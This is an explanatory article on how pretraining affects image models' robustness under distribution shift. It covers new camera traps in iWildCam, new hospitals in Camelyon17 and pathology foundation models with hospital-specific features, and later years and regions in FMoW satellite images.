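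Effective robustness isn't usefully defined on Camelyon17, where ID and OOD accuracy show no linear trend. Ordinary models with the same ID accuracy vary so widely in OOD accuracy that there is no typical value to subtract. One can still fit a curve to the results, but a pretrained model 15 points above it could be there by chance, since plenty of models trained from scratch would be just as far above it. Claims about how pretraining affects performance on Camelyon17 have to rest on OOD accuracy itself, averaged over many training runs and reported with its spread.

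The baseline is sound on FMoW. It is usable with care on iWildCam, where models trained from scratch fit the line loosely, ImageNet-pretrained models follow a separate line, and results on the old and new splits are not comparable. Miller and colleagues tested only three of the ten WILDS datasets. On the other seven, crediting pretraining with effective robustness first requires training enough ordinary models to find out whether a baseline exists.

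## How much does pretraining help at new camera traps?

Pretraining on ImageNet improved robustness more for new camera traps than for any other shift Miller and colleagues tested. A camera trap is a camera that ecologists leave at a fixed spot to take photos automatically when something moves in front of it. In the iWildCam task, a model trains on 129,809 of these photos and assigns each test photo to one of 182 classes. The ID test set has 8,154 photos that the training cameras took on other days, and the OOD test set has 42,791 photos from cameras not used in training.

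The background stays nearly the same in every photo from one camera but changes at the next. It is therefore a spurious feature, because a model can learn to predict "zebra" whenever it sees a particular waterhole, which works only at that camera. Many photos are taken at night, when the animal may be only a pale shape at the edge of the frame and the background is the easier clue. A species that passes one camera every evening may also never pass another, so what a model learns about which species are common can be wrong at the next site.

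Beery, Van Horn and Perona drew attention to the problem in 2018 with *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. According to Fergus (2026) in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, they found that tests on held-out photos from the training cameras substantially overstate accuracy at new locations, largely because models rely on the repeated backgrounds. ImageNet pretraining did not prevent this. Fergus also cites Schneider and colleagues, who fine-tuned six ImageNet-pretrained networks on 47,279 photos from Parks Canada. Their best model classified 95.6% of photos correctly at the training locations and 68.7% at unseen ones.

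Other models have done better at new sites. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a model trained in the United States that scored 81.8% on Canadian photos of the same species, and one from Gabon that reached 90% on 23,868 photos from 227 camera stations outside its training data. Accuracy at new sites varies widely between projects, and it is unclear how much of that variation is due to pretraining.

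### Pretraining on ImageNet moves models to a better line

Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained networks and models trained from scratch follow separate lines on iWildCam when macro F1 on new cameras is plotted against macro F1 on familiar ones. At the same score on familiar cameras, the pretrained networks scored higher on new ones, so they lost less under the shift. They also scored higher overall on both test sets. People had hoped pretraining would do this, and the result is an exception to the claim that it helps little in real deployments.

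The remaining loss is still large: the WILDS baseline, which already starts from ImageNet weights, loses 16 points of macro F1 at new cameras.

The size of the benefit also depends on the fine-tuning method. Miller and colleagues found that weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small during training, seemed to shift the relationship between the two scores. The models trained from scratch also fit their own line only loosely, so it is clearer that pretraining helped than how much it helped.

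Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining helps because ImageNet contains photos from many angles, while each camera trap has only one. A network that has learned from ImageNet to recognize things from any side may cope better when a new camera hangs higher or points downhill. They suggest the same could be true of lighting, pose and background, but they didn't test any of this.

### What the pretraining data have to contain

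In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested which properties of the pretraining data account for the ImageNet benefit. In each experiment, they changed one property, pretrained a range of standard networks on the altered data and fine-tuned them all on iWildCam. They then checked whether the line relating macro F1 at the training cameras to macro F1 at new cameras had moved, using the lines for models trained from scratch and models pretrained on all of ImageNet as references.

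The length of fine-tuning could have affected the comparison. Andreassen and colleagues had found that pretrained models are unusually robust midway through fine-tuning and lose this advantage later. If that happened here, stopping at different times would make the trend lines less clear. Ramanujan and colleagues saw no such pattern on iWildCam. Their models scattered around the ImageNet line at every stage, so the researchers could vary the stopping time to get models with a wide range of scores.

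The **quantity** of pretraining data mattered most. Models pretrained on fewer images were less robust, but 25,000 ImageNet images, about a fifth as many as in the iWildCam training set, were enough to make them far more robust than models trained from scratch. With 5,000 images, five for each class, the benefit was essentially gone. The same happened with subsets of iNaturalist, a collection of plant, animal and fungus photos that nature enthusiasts have checked.

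**Detail of the labels.** The team merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broader and broader ones, so that a terrier and a poodle eventually get the same label. Merging them into 232 classes lowered the line slightly. Merging further to 85 and then 37 didn't lower it any more, but there was another noticeable drop at 17. Networks pretrained with only five classes were still significantly more robust than those trained from scratch. On iNaturalist, merging 5,089 classes into 13 also lowered the line.

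About 400 ImageNet classes are animals and 600 are inanimate things. The team pretrained on each group separately, using roughly 600,000 images each time. Although the camera-trap task is all about animals, pretraining on animals gave only slightly higher F1 scores and about the same effective robustness. Some of the object photos also contain animals, but probably too few to explain the result, since only 1.1% of 20,000 expert-reviewed images had both kinds of label.

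**Variety of images.** Ramanujan and colleagues fixed the pretraining set at 60,000 labeled images and varied the number of classes. Robustness at new cameras did not change, even with four times as many classes and a quarter as many images per class. The result was the same with 300,000 images. They then varied the range of photos within each class, keeping the total number of images fixed. A broad class such as "bird" drew on four, eight or twelve of its ImageNet subclasses, and this had no effect either. They acknowledge that there must be a limit, since a dataset that repeated a single photo would hardly work.

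**Source of the images.** Pretraining on equal numbers of images from iNaturalist and ImageNet produced about the same robustness, although iNaturalist is much closer in subject to the task. Pretraining on about a million computer-generated fractals helped a little compared with no pretraining, but far less than natural photos did, even with about ten times as many fractals as photos. Images generated from text by Stable Diffusion worked much better. With 150,000 of them, the fine-tuned networks were as robust as with the same number of real photos. With 1.2 million, they were slightly less robust than with real photos, perhaps because Stable Diffusion tends to put one object in the middle of an uncluttered picture.

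Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that a network learns useful invariances from any reasonably diverse set of classes, and that beyond a certain level of diversity it no longer matters whether the images resemble the task. This is fairly consistent with the viewpoint conjecture, because a network could learn about viewpoint as well from chairs and trucks photographed from all sides as from dogs. But flat fractal patterns, which have no viewpoint in the ordinary sense, still helped somewhat, so viewpoint probably doesn't explain all of the benefit.

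The team also tested whether the findings held on DomainNet, which contains images of the same kinds of things in different styles. For most pairs of styles, ImageNet pretraining and training from scratch produced similar lines. The clear exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches, where pretraining helped. Here too, 5,000 ImageNet images gave no benefit, but 25,000 to 150,000 images all gave about the same moderate benefit, much less than full ImageNet. Merging the labels into 232 classes removed nearly all of the advantage, though it had hardly mattered on iWildCam. The amount of pretraining data and the detail of its labels seem to matter in both cases, but how much depends on the shift.

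### CLIP stayed on the ImageNet line

Pretraining on more images had kept raising the line, up to the full 1.3 million images in ImageNet. OpenAI trained its CLIP models on 400 million, about 300 times as many. If the trend had continued, CLIP would have been well above the ImageNet line.

Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned five CLIP models on iWildCam, and each did about as well at new cameras as an ImageNet model with the same score at familiar ones. Three of the CLIP models were OpenAI's and used a vision transformer as the image network. The other two used a ResNet-50, an older kind of network, and were pretrained on 15 million image-text pairs each, one from YFCC and one from LAION. When scores at new cameras are plotted against scores at familiar ones, all five fall on the same line as the ImageNet models. Different pretraining data moved the scores up or down this line, so CLIP models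 that did better at new cameras also did better at familiar ones.

The extra web data could improve OOD performance but added no effective robustness beyond ImageNet pretraining. Compared with models trained from scratch, both CLIP and networks pretrained on a few tens of thousands of ordinary photos have substantial effective robustness on iWildCam.

Using more pretraining images helps a lot up to a million, then stops helping. One possible explanation is that general photos can teach a network to cope with a new angle or different light, and a million may be enough for that, but more of them won't teach it which animals live near a particular camera. Another is that fine-tuning removed the robustness that further pretraining had added. CLIP's robustness on ImageNet variants came from zero-shot use, and Ramanujan and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models on iWildCam. Skipping fine-tuning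 doesn't solve the problem, since CLIP's zero-shot performance on this dataset is poor, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes.

Ramanujan and colleagues provide a little more evidence for saturation. They pretrained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million image-text pairs and tested them zero-shot on ImageNetV2 and a set of sketches. All were more robust than models trained only on ImageNet, but the tenfold difference in data did not noticeably change their robustness. The CLIP models were not fine-tuned, so fine-tuning can't explain this result. But the tests used ImageNet variants rather than camera traps, and the team guesses that an effect would only appear with much larger differences in scale.

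Five models are limited evidence, and Ramanujan and colleagues themselves call these experiments preliminary. There is some scatter even around the ImageNet line, and each macro F1 score is uncertain, so a modest improvement from web-scale pretraining could easily have gone unnoticed. Five models would probably have been enough to show a second jump as large as the one from random weights to ImageNet. The models pretrained on the most data also differed from the ResNets in architecture, so data alone may not explain the difference between them. The experiments also cover only one dataset and one standard way of fine-tuning. They are good evidence only against a large extra gain at new camera traps under ordinary fine-tuning.

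### Wildlife models at cameras outside their training data

iNaturalist photos show wildlife, but people took them, usually with the animal in plain view. Several groups have since trained on actual camera-trap photos on a much larger scale. SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, learned from over 65 million images.

Most such systems work in two steps. A detector, often MegaDetector, finds the animals and discards empty photos, and a classifier then identifies each animal from a cropped image. Cropping addresses the background problem directly by removing much of the background before classification. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, compared classification with and without cropping on a very large dataset and found that cropping improved macro F1 by around 25%. They still list lower accuracy outside the training ecosystems among the weaknesses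 of AI tools for camera traps.

Fergus tested several systems on British photos from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. The test set had 20,212 images, including 2,857 with no animal, after people checked every label by hand and Fergus removed sequences that overlapped with his own training archive. In the main comparison, a model only had to identify the animal at a fairly coarse level, so any squirrel label was correct for a squirrel. SpeciesNet got 73.4% right, while DeepFaune, a European classifier from a French-led consortium, got 91.4%. Two versions that Fergus had fine-tuned on British animals scored 88.8% and 90.6%.

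SpeciesNet scored low for a model trained on 65 million images, in large part because it gives a broad answer, such as "rabbit and hare family", when its confidence is low, and many of these answers received no credit. Averaged over species, its precision was the highest of all the models tested (0.911) and its recall the lowest (0.605). Fergus had no score for SpeciesNet at cameras from its own training data, so we can't tell from this test how much its performance dropped in Britain.

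His other experiment is more informative about pretraining. He started from two DeepFaune classifiers, one built on DINOv2 and the other on its successor, DINOv3. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are general image models trained on very large collections of unlabeled photos. He fine-tuned each classifier with the same recipe on a tenth or all of his 42,719 cropped training images. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column covers 1,850 images from contributors with no known overlap with the training archive.

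| Starting model | Training crops used | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy, separate contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-based | 10% | 0.990 | 0.838 | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| DINOv2-based | 100% | 0.993 | 0.839 | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| DINOv3-based | 10% | 0.991 | 0.846 | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| DINOv3-based | 100% | 0.994 | 0.857 | 90.3% | 90.4% |

Ten times as much local data made almost no difference. The starting models could already recognize European wildlife, and even the smaller training set brought the ID score close to its maximum, so there was little room to improve.

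The newer starting model was up to 2.4 points more accurate on the full test set, with almost no change in ID scores, but it had no advantage on the photos from separate contributors. Some of the other contributors may have used cameras that also supplied training photos, so the gain may mainly reflect better accuracy at sites that were not entirely new, rather than greater robustness. The separate set is too small to settle differences of one or two points, and the two starting models differed in input resolution as well as pretraining.

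The ID macro F1 scores in this table are for single cropped animals, while the OOD scores are for whole photos and include the detector's mistakes, so the difference between them is not a valid measure of the gap. Macro F1 also gives three photos of muntjac, a small deer, as much weight as 5,361 photos of roe deer, and every model failed on all three muntjac photos. Without that species, the released DINOv2-based version would score about 0.915 instead of 0.850.

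Still, accuracy was roughly 90% on the photos from separate British contributors and 90% in Gabon, much higher than the 68.7% from Parks Canada, although the species and the scoring differ.

BioCLIP 2 adapts CLIP to living things by starting from CLIP's weights and training on TreeOfLife-200M, a very large collection of species images. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports a zero-shot improvement of over 20% on camera-trap photos compared with the first BioCLIP, and an average improvement of 30.1% over the original CLIP across its species-recognition tests. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) then tested it zero-shot at 546 cameras from 17 datasets, with a list of the species expected at each camera. Accuracy varied widely, exceeding 90% at 161 cameras but reaching only 50–80% at another 162. Jeon and colleagues consider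 predicting which group a new camera will fall into an open problem.

Specialist data seem to have raised accuracy on camera-trap photos. It is much harder to tell whether they also narrowed the gap between familiar and new cameras, because these tests lack a comparable score at familiar cameras. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is still the one between iNaturalist and ImageNet, where data about living things did not improve effective robustness. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that features from ImageNet beat those from SpeciesNet and BioCLIP, but its task was to detect species missing from the training data rather than to recognize known species at a new camera.

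In *CATALOG* (2024), a CLIP image network with a classifier trained on the Terra Incognita photos scored 77.6% at the training cameras and 71.9% at new ones, a gap of 5.7 points. But in *WildIng* (2026), CLIP used zero-shot, with no training on either set of cameras, also scored lower at the new cameras, 34.7% compared with 39.1%. The photos from the new cameras are therefore probably harder to classify, which would explain part of the trained model's gap.

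Labeling some of a camera's photos and fine-tuning on them can make a pretrained model less accurate on that camera's later photos. Jeon and colleagues simulated this by training BioCLIP 2 on everything a camera had recorded so far and testing it on the next period, typically a month. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on all 20 cameras for which they give individual results, and the average fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. The training photos were few and mostly of one or two species, and both the scenery and the animals had changed by the next period. Adjusting only a small part of the network and compensating for the imbalance between species raised the average to 82.2%.

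## How much does pretraining help at new hospitals?

Tumors have much the same structure at any hospital, but images of them can look quite different. Laboratories preserve and slice tissue differently, and their stains vary in how pink or purple they turn out. The scanners that digitize the slides also differ in the color and sharpness of the images they produce.

Patients also differ between hospitals. Koh and colleagues point out that some hospitals see older or sicker people, and that a cancer subtype can be rare at one hospital and common at another. A specialist cancer center will have a larger share of malignant slides than a general hospital. The labels can shift too, since doctors may classify borderline conditions differently.

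Pretraining could plausibly help with some of these differences more than others. A network pretrained on slides from hundreds of laboratories could have learned that a pinker stain doesn't indicate disease. But it can't learn from pretraining how common a disease is at a hospital missing from its data.

### Camelyon17 tests one unusual hospital

Camelyon17 mainly tests whether a model can classify patches from slides that look different from its training slides. It has 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Each patch is 96 pixels wide and counts as tumor if its central 32-pixel square contains any tumor tissue. Half the patches in every data split count as tumor, so changes in prevalence don't affect the results.

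The 302,436 training patches come from three hospitals, while a fourth is used for validation and a fifth for testing. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. The baseline model that scored 70.3% there scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital, which was also absent from the training data. The 84.9% is somewhat inflated because the team used that hospital to decide when to stop training. Still, the drop of almost 23 points at the test hospital seems to be partly due to their choice of hospital. Koh and colleagues warn that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough.

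Accuracy at the test hospital also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points compared with 3.1 at the validation hospital. Some runs did well everywhere, but they couldn't be reliably identified from the training and validation data. This matters because a hospital would install one model, not the average of ten. WILDS calls for ten runs per Camelyon17 submission, compared with three for most other datasets.

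### Scores above 95%

Pretrained models have since closed most of this gap. On the WILDS leaderboard, a fine-tuned CLIP model scores over 95% at the test hospital. This is strong evidence that web-scale pretraining can work in real deployments, even on medical images that look nothing like ordinary web photos.

It is harder to tell how much of the roughly 25-point gain comes from the web images. The CLIP model is also a larger and newer kind of network than the baseline, and the details of fine-tuning affect the result. Color augmentation, the random color changes that helped in Miller and colleagues' experiments, can also produce much of such a gain without extra data. Koh and colleagues cite work by Tellez and colleagues in which stain-specific augmentation closed the gap between familiar and new hospitals on a variant of this dataset. For this reason, the main Camelyon17 leaderboard excludes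 color-specific methods as well as pretraining. The ten test slides have also been public for years, so some of the improvement could be specific to them.

Pathology foundation models are pretrained on pathology slides instead of web photos, mostly without labels. They turn each patch of a slide into a list of features that other researchers can use for their own tasks. UNI was trained on about 100,000 slides and Virchow on 1.5 million. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that because these slides come from many laboratories, the models should cope better with new stains and scanners than a network pretrained on ImageNet.

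Pretraining on pathology data clearly improves accuracy in general. On THUNDER, a public benchmark of pathology tasks, linear probes scored an average of 83.9 with features from UNI2-h, UNI's successor, compared with 75.3 for DINOv2-L, a general image model, and 71.3 for CLIP-L/14, the larger of two CLIP models. These averages cover many datasets and provide little evidence about new hospitals in particular.

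THUNDER also reports zero-shot results. Two of its datasets, the WILDS version of Camelyon17 and PatchCamelyon, contain lymph node patches from the Camelyon challenges. PatchCamelyon comes from a challenge before Camelyon17, with slides from only two hospitals. The results are F1 scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the accuracies above.

| Model | Pretraining domain | Camelyon17, WILDS version | PatchCamelyon |
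|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | pathology | 89.4 | 71.4 |
| CONCH | pathology | 83.2 | 57.8 |
| MUSK | pathology | 71.2 | 53.5 |
| CLIP-L/14 | general web images | 70.2 | 55.6 |
| CLIP-B/32 | general web images | 56.8 | 48.1 |
| PLIP | pathology | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| QuiltNet | pathology | 44.3 | 65.8 |

KEEP scored far higher than CLIP on both datasets, so the right pathology pretraining can help a lot. But PLIP scored below both CLIP models on both datasets, and QuiltNet scored lowest on one and second highest on the other. A high score on one set of Camelyon patches is thus weak evidence of a high score on another, even when the task is nearly identical. Some of these differences may come from the wording of the labels, because zero-shot scores depend heavily on how well that wording suits the model.

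### Features that identify the hospital

A model can be accurate at a new hospital and still encode information that will cause errors elsewhere. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine pathology foundation models for such information. A *batch effect* is a systematic technical difference between groups of samples, such as slides from two laboratories. If pretraining had taught the models to ignore these differences, it should be impossible to tell which hospital a patch came from using its features.

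Linear probes identified the hospital almost perfectly on Camelyon16, which has slides from two hospitals. On lung cancer slides from five sources, they were over 90% accurate for most models, compared with about 20% for guessing. The newer models, which had more pretraining data and did better on other tasks, generally had stronger hospital signatures.

A signature like this becomes harmful when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, as they would be if a cancer center supplied most of the tumors and a general hospital supplied most of the healthy tissue.

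An invented example shows how that leads to a wrong diagnosis. Say that a network produces two numbers for each patch. The tumor number averages +1 for tumor and −1 for normal tissue, with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital number averages +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. In the training data, all the tumors come from A and all the normal tissue comes from B, so both numbers predict the label. If the noise in the two numbers is independent, the best linear classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, which gives

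score = 1 · (tumor number) + 4 · (hospital number).

The classifier predicts a tumor when the score is positive. For tumors from hospital A, the score averages 5 with a standard deviation of √(1 + 16 · 0.25), or about 2.24, so the classifier gets 98.7% of them right. For tumors from hospital B, the score averages 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier calls about 91% of them normal. If the training data had been balanced, the classifier would have given the hospital number no weight, and its accuracy would have been 84% at both hospitals. The confounded classifier therefore looks better in the developers' own tests.

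Kömen and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment. They trained linear probes on 30,000 patches from Camelyon16, half tumor and half normal, and varied how the tumor patches were split between the two hospitals. In the balanced version, half of each hospital's patches showed tumor. In the most extreme version, one hospital supplied all the tumor patches and the other all the normal ones. They tested every probe on the same set, which reversed the most extreme split, so all its tumor patches came from the hospital that had supplied only normal tissue.

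In the extreme case, accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training data to below 50%, and to below 20% for some models. It had already dropped substantially when 83% of one hospital's training patches and 17% of the other's showed tumor. The extreme case was designed as a worst case, and few real deployments would completely reverse the link between hospital and diagnosis. Still, it shows that classifiers built on features from large-scale pretraining can be very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the few labeled slides used to train them.

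Newer models such as UNI and Virchow did slightly better than older ones in the intermediate cases, even though their features carried stronger hospital signatures. How easily a probe can identify the hospital from a model's features is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the signature will hurt the model's performance.

### The robustness index

What should matter more is whether the hospital or the biology dominates the features. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a way to measure this. They took 2,000 patches from five medical centers and five types of cancer, and found the 50 nearest neighbors of each patch in a model's feature space. Their *robustness index* is

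R = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same medical center),

with both counts added up over all patches. A value above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than medical center on which patches lie close together.

Of the ten public models tested, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and UNI 0.88. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84, so newer models aren't always more robust.

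de Jong and colleagues also traced errors back to the medical center. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives a patch the most common label among its neighbors, so one can look up which neighbors caused a mistake. They did this for breast and colon cancer, which both had slides from all five centers. If the center had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbors would come from the same center as the misclassified patch. For the closest misleading neighbors under Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95%.

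A small model designed to be more robust did encode less information about the center. A logistic regression on its features identified the center 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Virchow2. But this is of little use, because the features also held less information about the disease. A regression on them identified the cancer type only 49% of the time, compared with 79% for Virchow2.

The two research groups then combined their work in PathoROB, a public benchmark that BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, announced in June 2026 along with a paper in *Nature Communications*. It covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers. The index is slightly different in this version. In the original, a neighbor with the same cancer type and the same center counted on both sides of the ratio, which told us nothing about which of the two mattered more. PathoROB counts only the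 neighbors that separate them:

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbors with the same biology from other centers and OS is the number with other biology from the same center. The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that biology and center are evenly matched.

According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), all 20 models in the study had robustness deficits, with scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692), and models trained on both images and text were among the most robust. This is evidence for pretraining on large and varied pathology collections, but it doesn't show how well any of these models would diagnose patients at a new hospital. BIFOLD also describes a case in which a model confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated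 with healthy tissue.

Developers have begun to compete on the index. *Atlas 2* (2026) describes its models as the most robust so far, but Aignostics, the company behind them, also helped create PathoROB, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### A general image model in the middle of the ranking

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a serious weakness in the index. On the Camelyon part of PathoROB, most patches have no SO or OS neighbors among their 11 nearest, because those neighbors usually come from the same hospital and have the same biology as the patch itself. The index excludes such patches, which left only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the model. Two models' scores could therefore describe quite different sets of patches.

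Their alternative gives every patch a score, called the margin, between −1 and 1. It compares two average distances, one to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals and one to the five nearest patches with different biology from the same hospital. The margin is positive if the patches with the same biology are closer. The table shows some of their Camelyon results. The two accuracy columns come from nearest-neighbor classifiers that predict tumor or hospital from the features.

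| Model | Tumor accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Robustness index | Median margin | Patches with zero or negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
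| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (natural images) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L detect tumors equally well but are near opposite ends of the robustness ranking. Their tumor scores don't come from a held-out hospital, so they aren't comparable to the WILDS results.

DINOv2-B, the general image model in the last row, reveals the hospital less than any of the 20 pathology models do, and its median margin is higher than those of 11 of them. Pretraining on slides made the models better at recognizing tumors, but for many of them it strengthened the hospital signature more than it improved tumor recognition. Grisi and colleagues explain that this kind of training rewards a network for capturing any structure that recurs in the data, and a laboratory's stain recurs just as reliably as a type of cell. The best pathology models do beat DINOv2-B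 on both tumor accuracy and margin, so training on slides doesn't have to cause this problem.

Models with higher median margins also lost less accuracy when Grisi and colleagues gave linear probes a shortcut to exploit, so the margin also indicates how vulnerable a classifier built on the features is to shortcuts. But even the best model had some patches whose features reflected the hospital more than the biology.

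Diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide rather than a single patch. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that, across models and datasets, whole-slide accuracy also fell as the link between medical center and label in the training data became stronger.

Other results are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumors under controlled changes of stain and scanner. UNI-v2, Virchow and another foundation model, TITAN, were fairly robust, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. Kömen and colleagues also made the hospital correlate with the diagnosis, so a model could easily pass one study's test and fail the other's.

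*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tested 306 classifiers for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumors, under four simulated staining conditions. The classifiers' accuracy under the original staining was only weakly related to their robustness.

### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

Kömen and colleagues built their confounded training sets on purpose, but a study of chest X-rays found a strong confounder in ordinary hospital data. Koh and colleagues cite that study as an early example of models failing at new hospitals.

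In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The networks could identify which of the two sources an image came from with over 99.9% accuracy.

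The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The 0.931 is less impressive given that a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861. The rule scores this high because most of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most of the images without it came from NIH.

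Training on data from more hospitals doesn't always improve performance at new ones. A second hospital usually adds variety to the training data, but it can also give the model a new shortcut if the disease is much more common there. Zech and colleagues found significantly lower performance at outside hospitals in only three of their five comparisons.

Models can also use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models which encoded more demographic information tended to be less fair, meaning their error rates differed more between groups of patients. Removing the shortcuts could make a model fair at the hospitals it was trained on, but often not at new ones. The models that were fairest at new hospitals were often those that encoded the least demographic information. A hospital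 that buys such a model therefore can't rely on the developer's fairness tests and needs to test the model on its own patients.

### What the remedies achieve

Stain normalization, a common remedy, recolors every slide to match a standard. Kömen and colleagues tried two standard methods, but linear probes could still identify the hospital with over 97% accuracy on Camelyon16 for most models. Normalization improved tumor detection when the training data were confounded, but in the extreme case detection remained below chance.

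The scanner may be one source of those traces. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plots the Phikon-v2 features of Camelyon patches from five hospitals. Features from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model form one cluster, while those from the other two, which each used a different model, form separate clusters.

Another approach is to correct the features after the model produces them. PathoROB's researchers combined this kind of batch correction with stain normalization, but according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, performance still dropped across medical centers.

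Better training data seem to help more. In the Camelyon16 experiment, balanced data were enough for over 90% accuracy without any change to the foundation models, but balancing requires examples of every diagnosis from every hospital. On Camelyon17, a single slide from the new hospital raised accuracy by almost 12 points. For whole slides, *Do Center Biases Propagate?* found that the method of combining patches also matters. Attention-based pooling, in which a model learns how much weight to give each patch, was generally more robust to a confounded training set than the alternatives.

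Several groups now retrain the foundation models themselves. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten of them to be less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners. The models' average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On the Camelyon data, the index rose from 0.544 to 0.901 for UNI2-h and from 0.019 to 0.702 for Phikon-v2, but only from 0.011 to 0.244 for the original Phikon. None of the five Camelyon hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new hospitals.

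*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366, and most models ended near 0.9. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead used strong image augmentation to train a small add-on to a foundation model, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features.

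These are large improvements in how the features are arranged, but accuracy on practical tasks improved much less. Across 63 whole-slide tasks, such as grading tumors and predicting survival, the average score of the ten models that Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned rose from 54.9 to 56.6. They report no trade-off between robustness and performance. That is true of the overall rankings, but on THUNDER's linear probes, four of the ten models lost 0.3 to 1.1 points of accuracy.

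## How much does pretraining help on satellite images of other regions and later years?

Satellite images show schools, shopping malls and houses, which are also common in web photos, but from far above. On FMoW, the WILDS dataset of land use, pretraining on ordinary photos made models more accurate in both earlier and later years. But their accuracy still fell in later years by about as much as expected for models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on earlier years, so pretraining did not make them more robust.

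An FMoW model sorts each image into one of 62 categories of building or land use. Koh and colleagues train on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. They test on 11,327 other images from those years and on 22,108 images from 2016 onward. All the test images show places absent from the training set. In practice, too, land-use labels tend to cover only certain years and places, because someone usually has to verify them on the ground or pay experts to make them.

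### The gap between regions appears only in later years

The standard WILDS model correctly classifies 59.7% of the test images from the training years and 53.0% of those from 2016 onward. The loss grows with time, and for 2017, the last year in the dataset, accuracy is only 48.1%. But these averages hide a much larger drop in one region:

| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016 onward | Change |
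|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |

In the training years, Africa was one of the two easiest regions, and a check for regional bias in 2013 would have found no sign that the model would fail there. The disparity appears only when the years change as well, so the two shifts together hurt performance far more than either does alone.

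The official worst-region score understates the drop in Africa. In the training years, accuracy was lowest in Europe or Asia, so the 26-point drop in that score is the difference between accuracy in one of those regions in the training years and accuracy in Africa in later years. On African images alone, accuracy fell by almost 37 points.

The later images are not much harder in themselves. In the mixed-to-test comparison, where half of the training images came from 2013 to 2018, worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose to 48.6% and average accuracy to 57.4%. Average accuracy on the earlier test images hardly changed.

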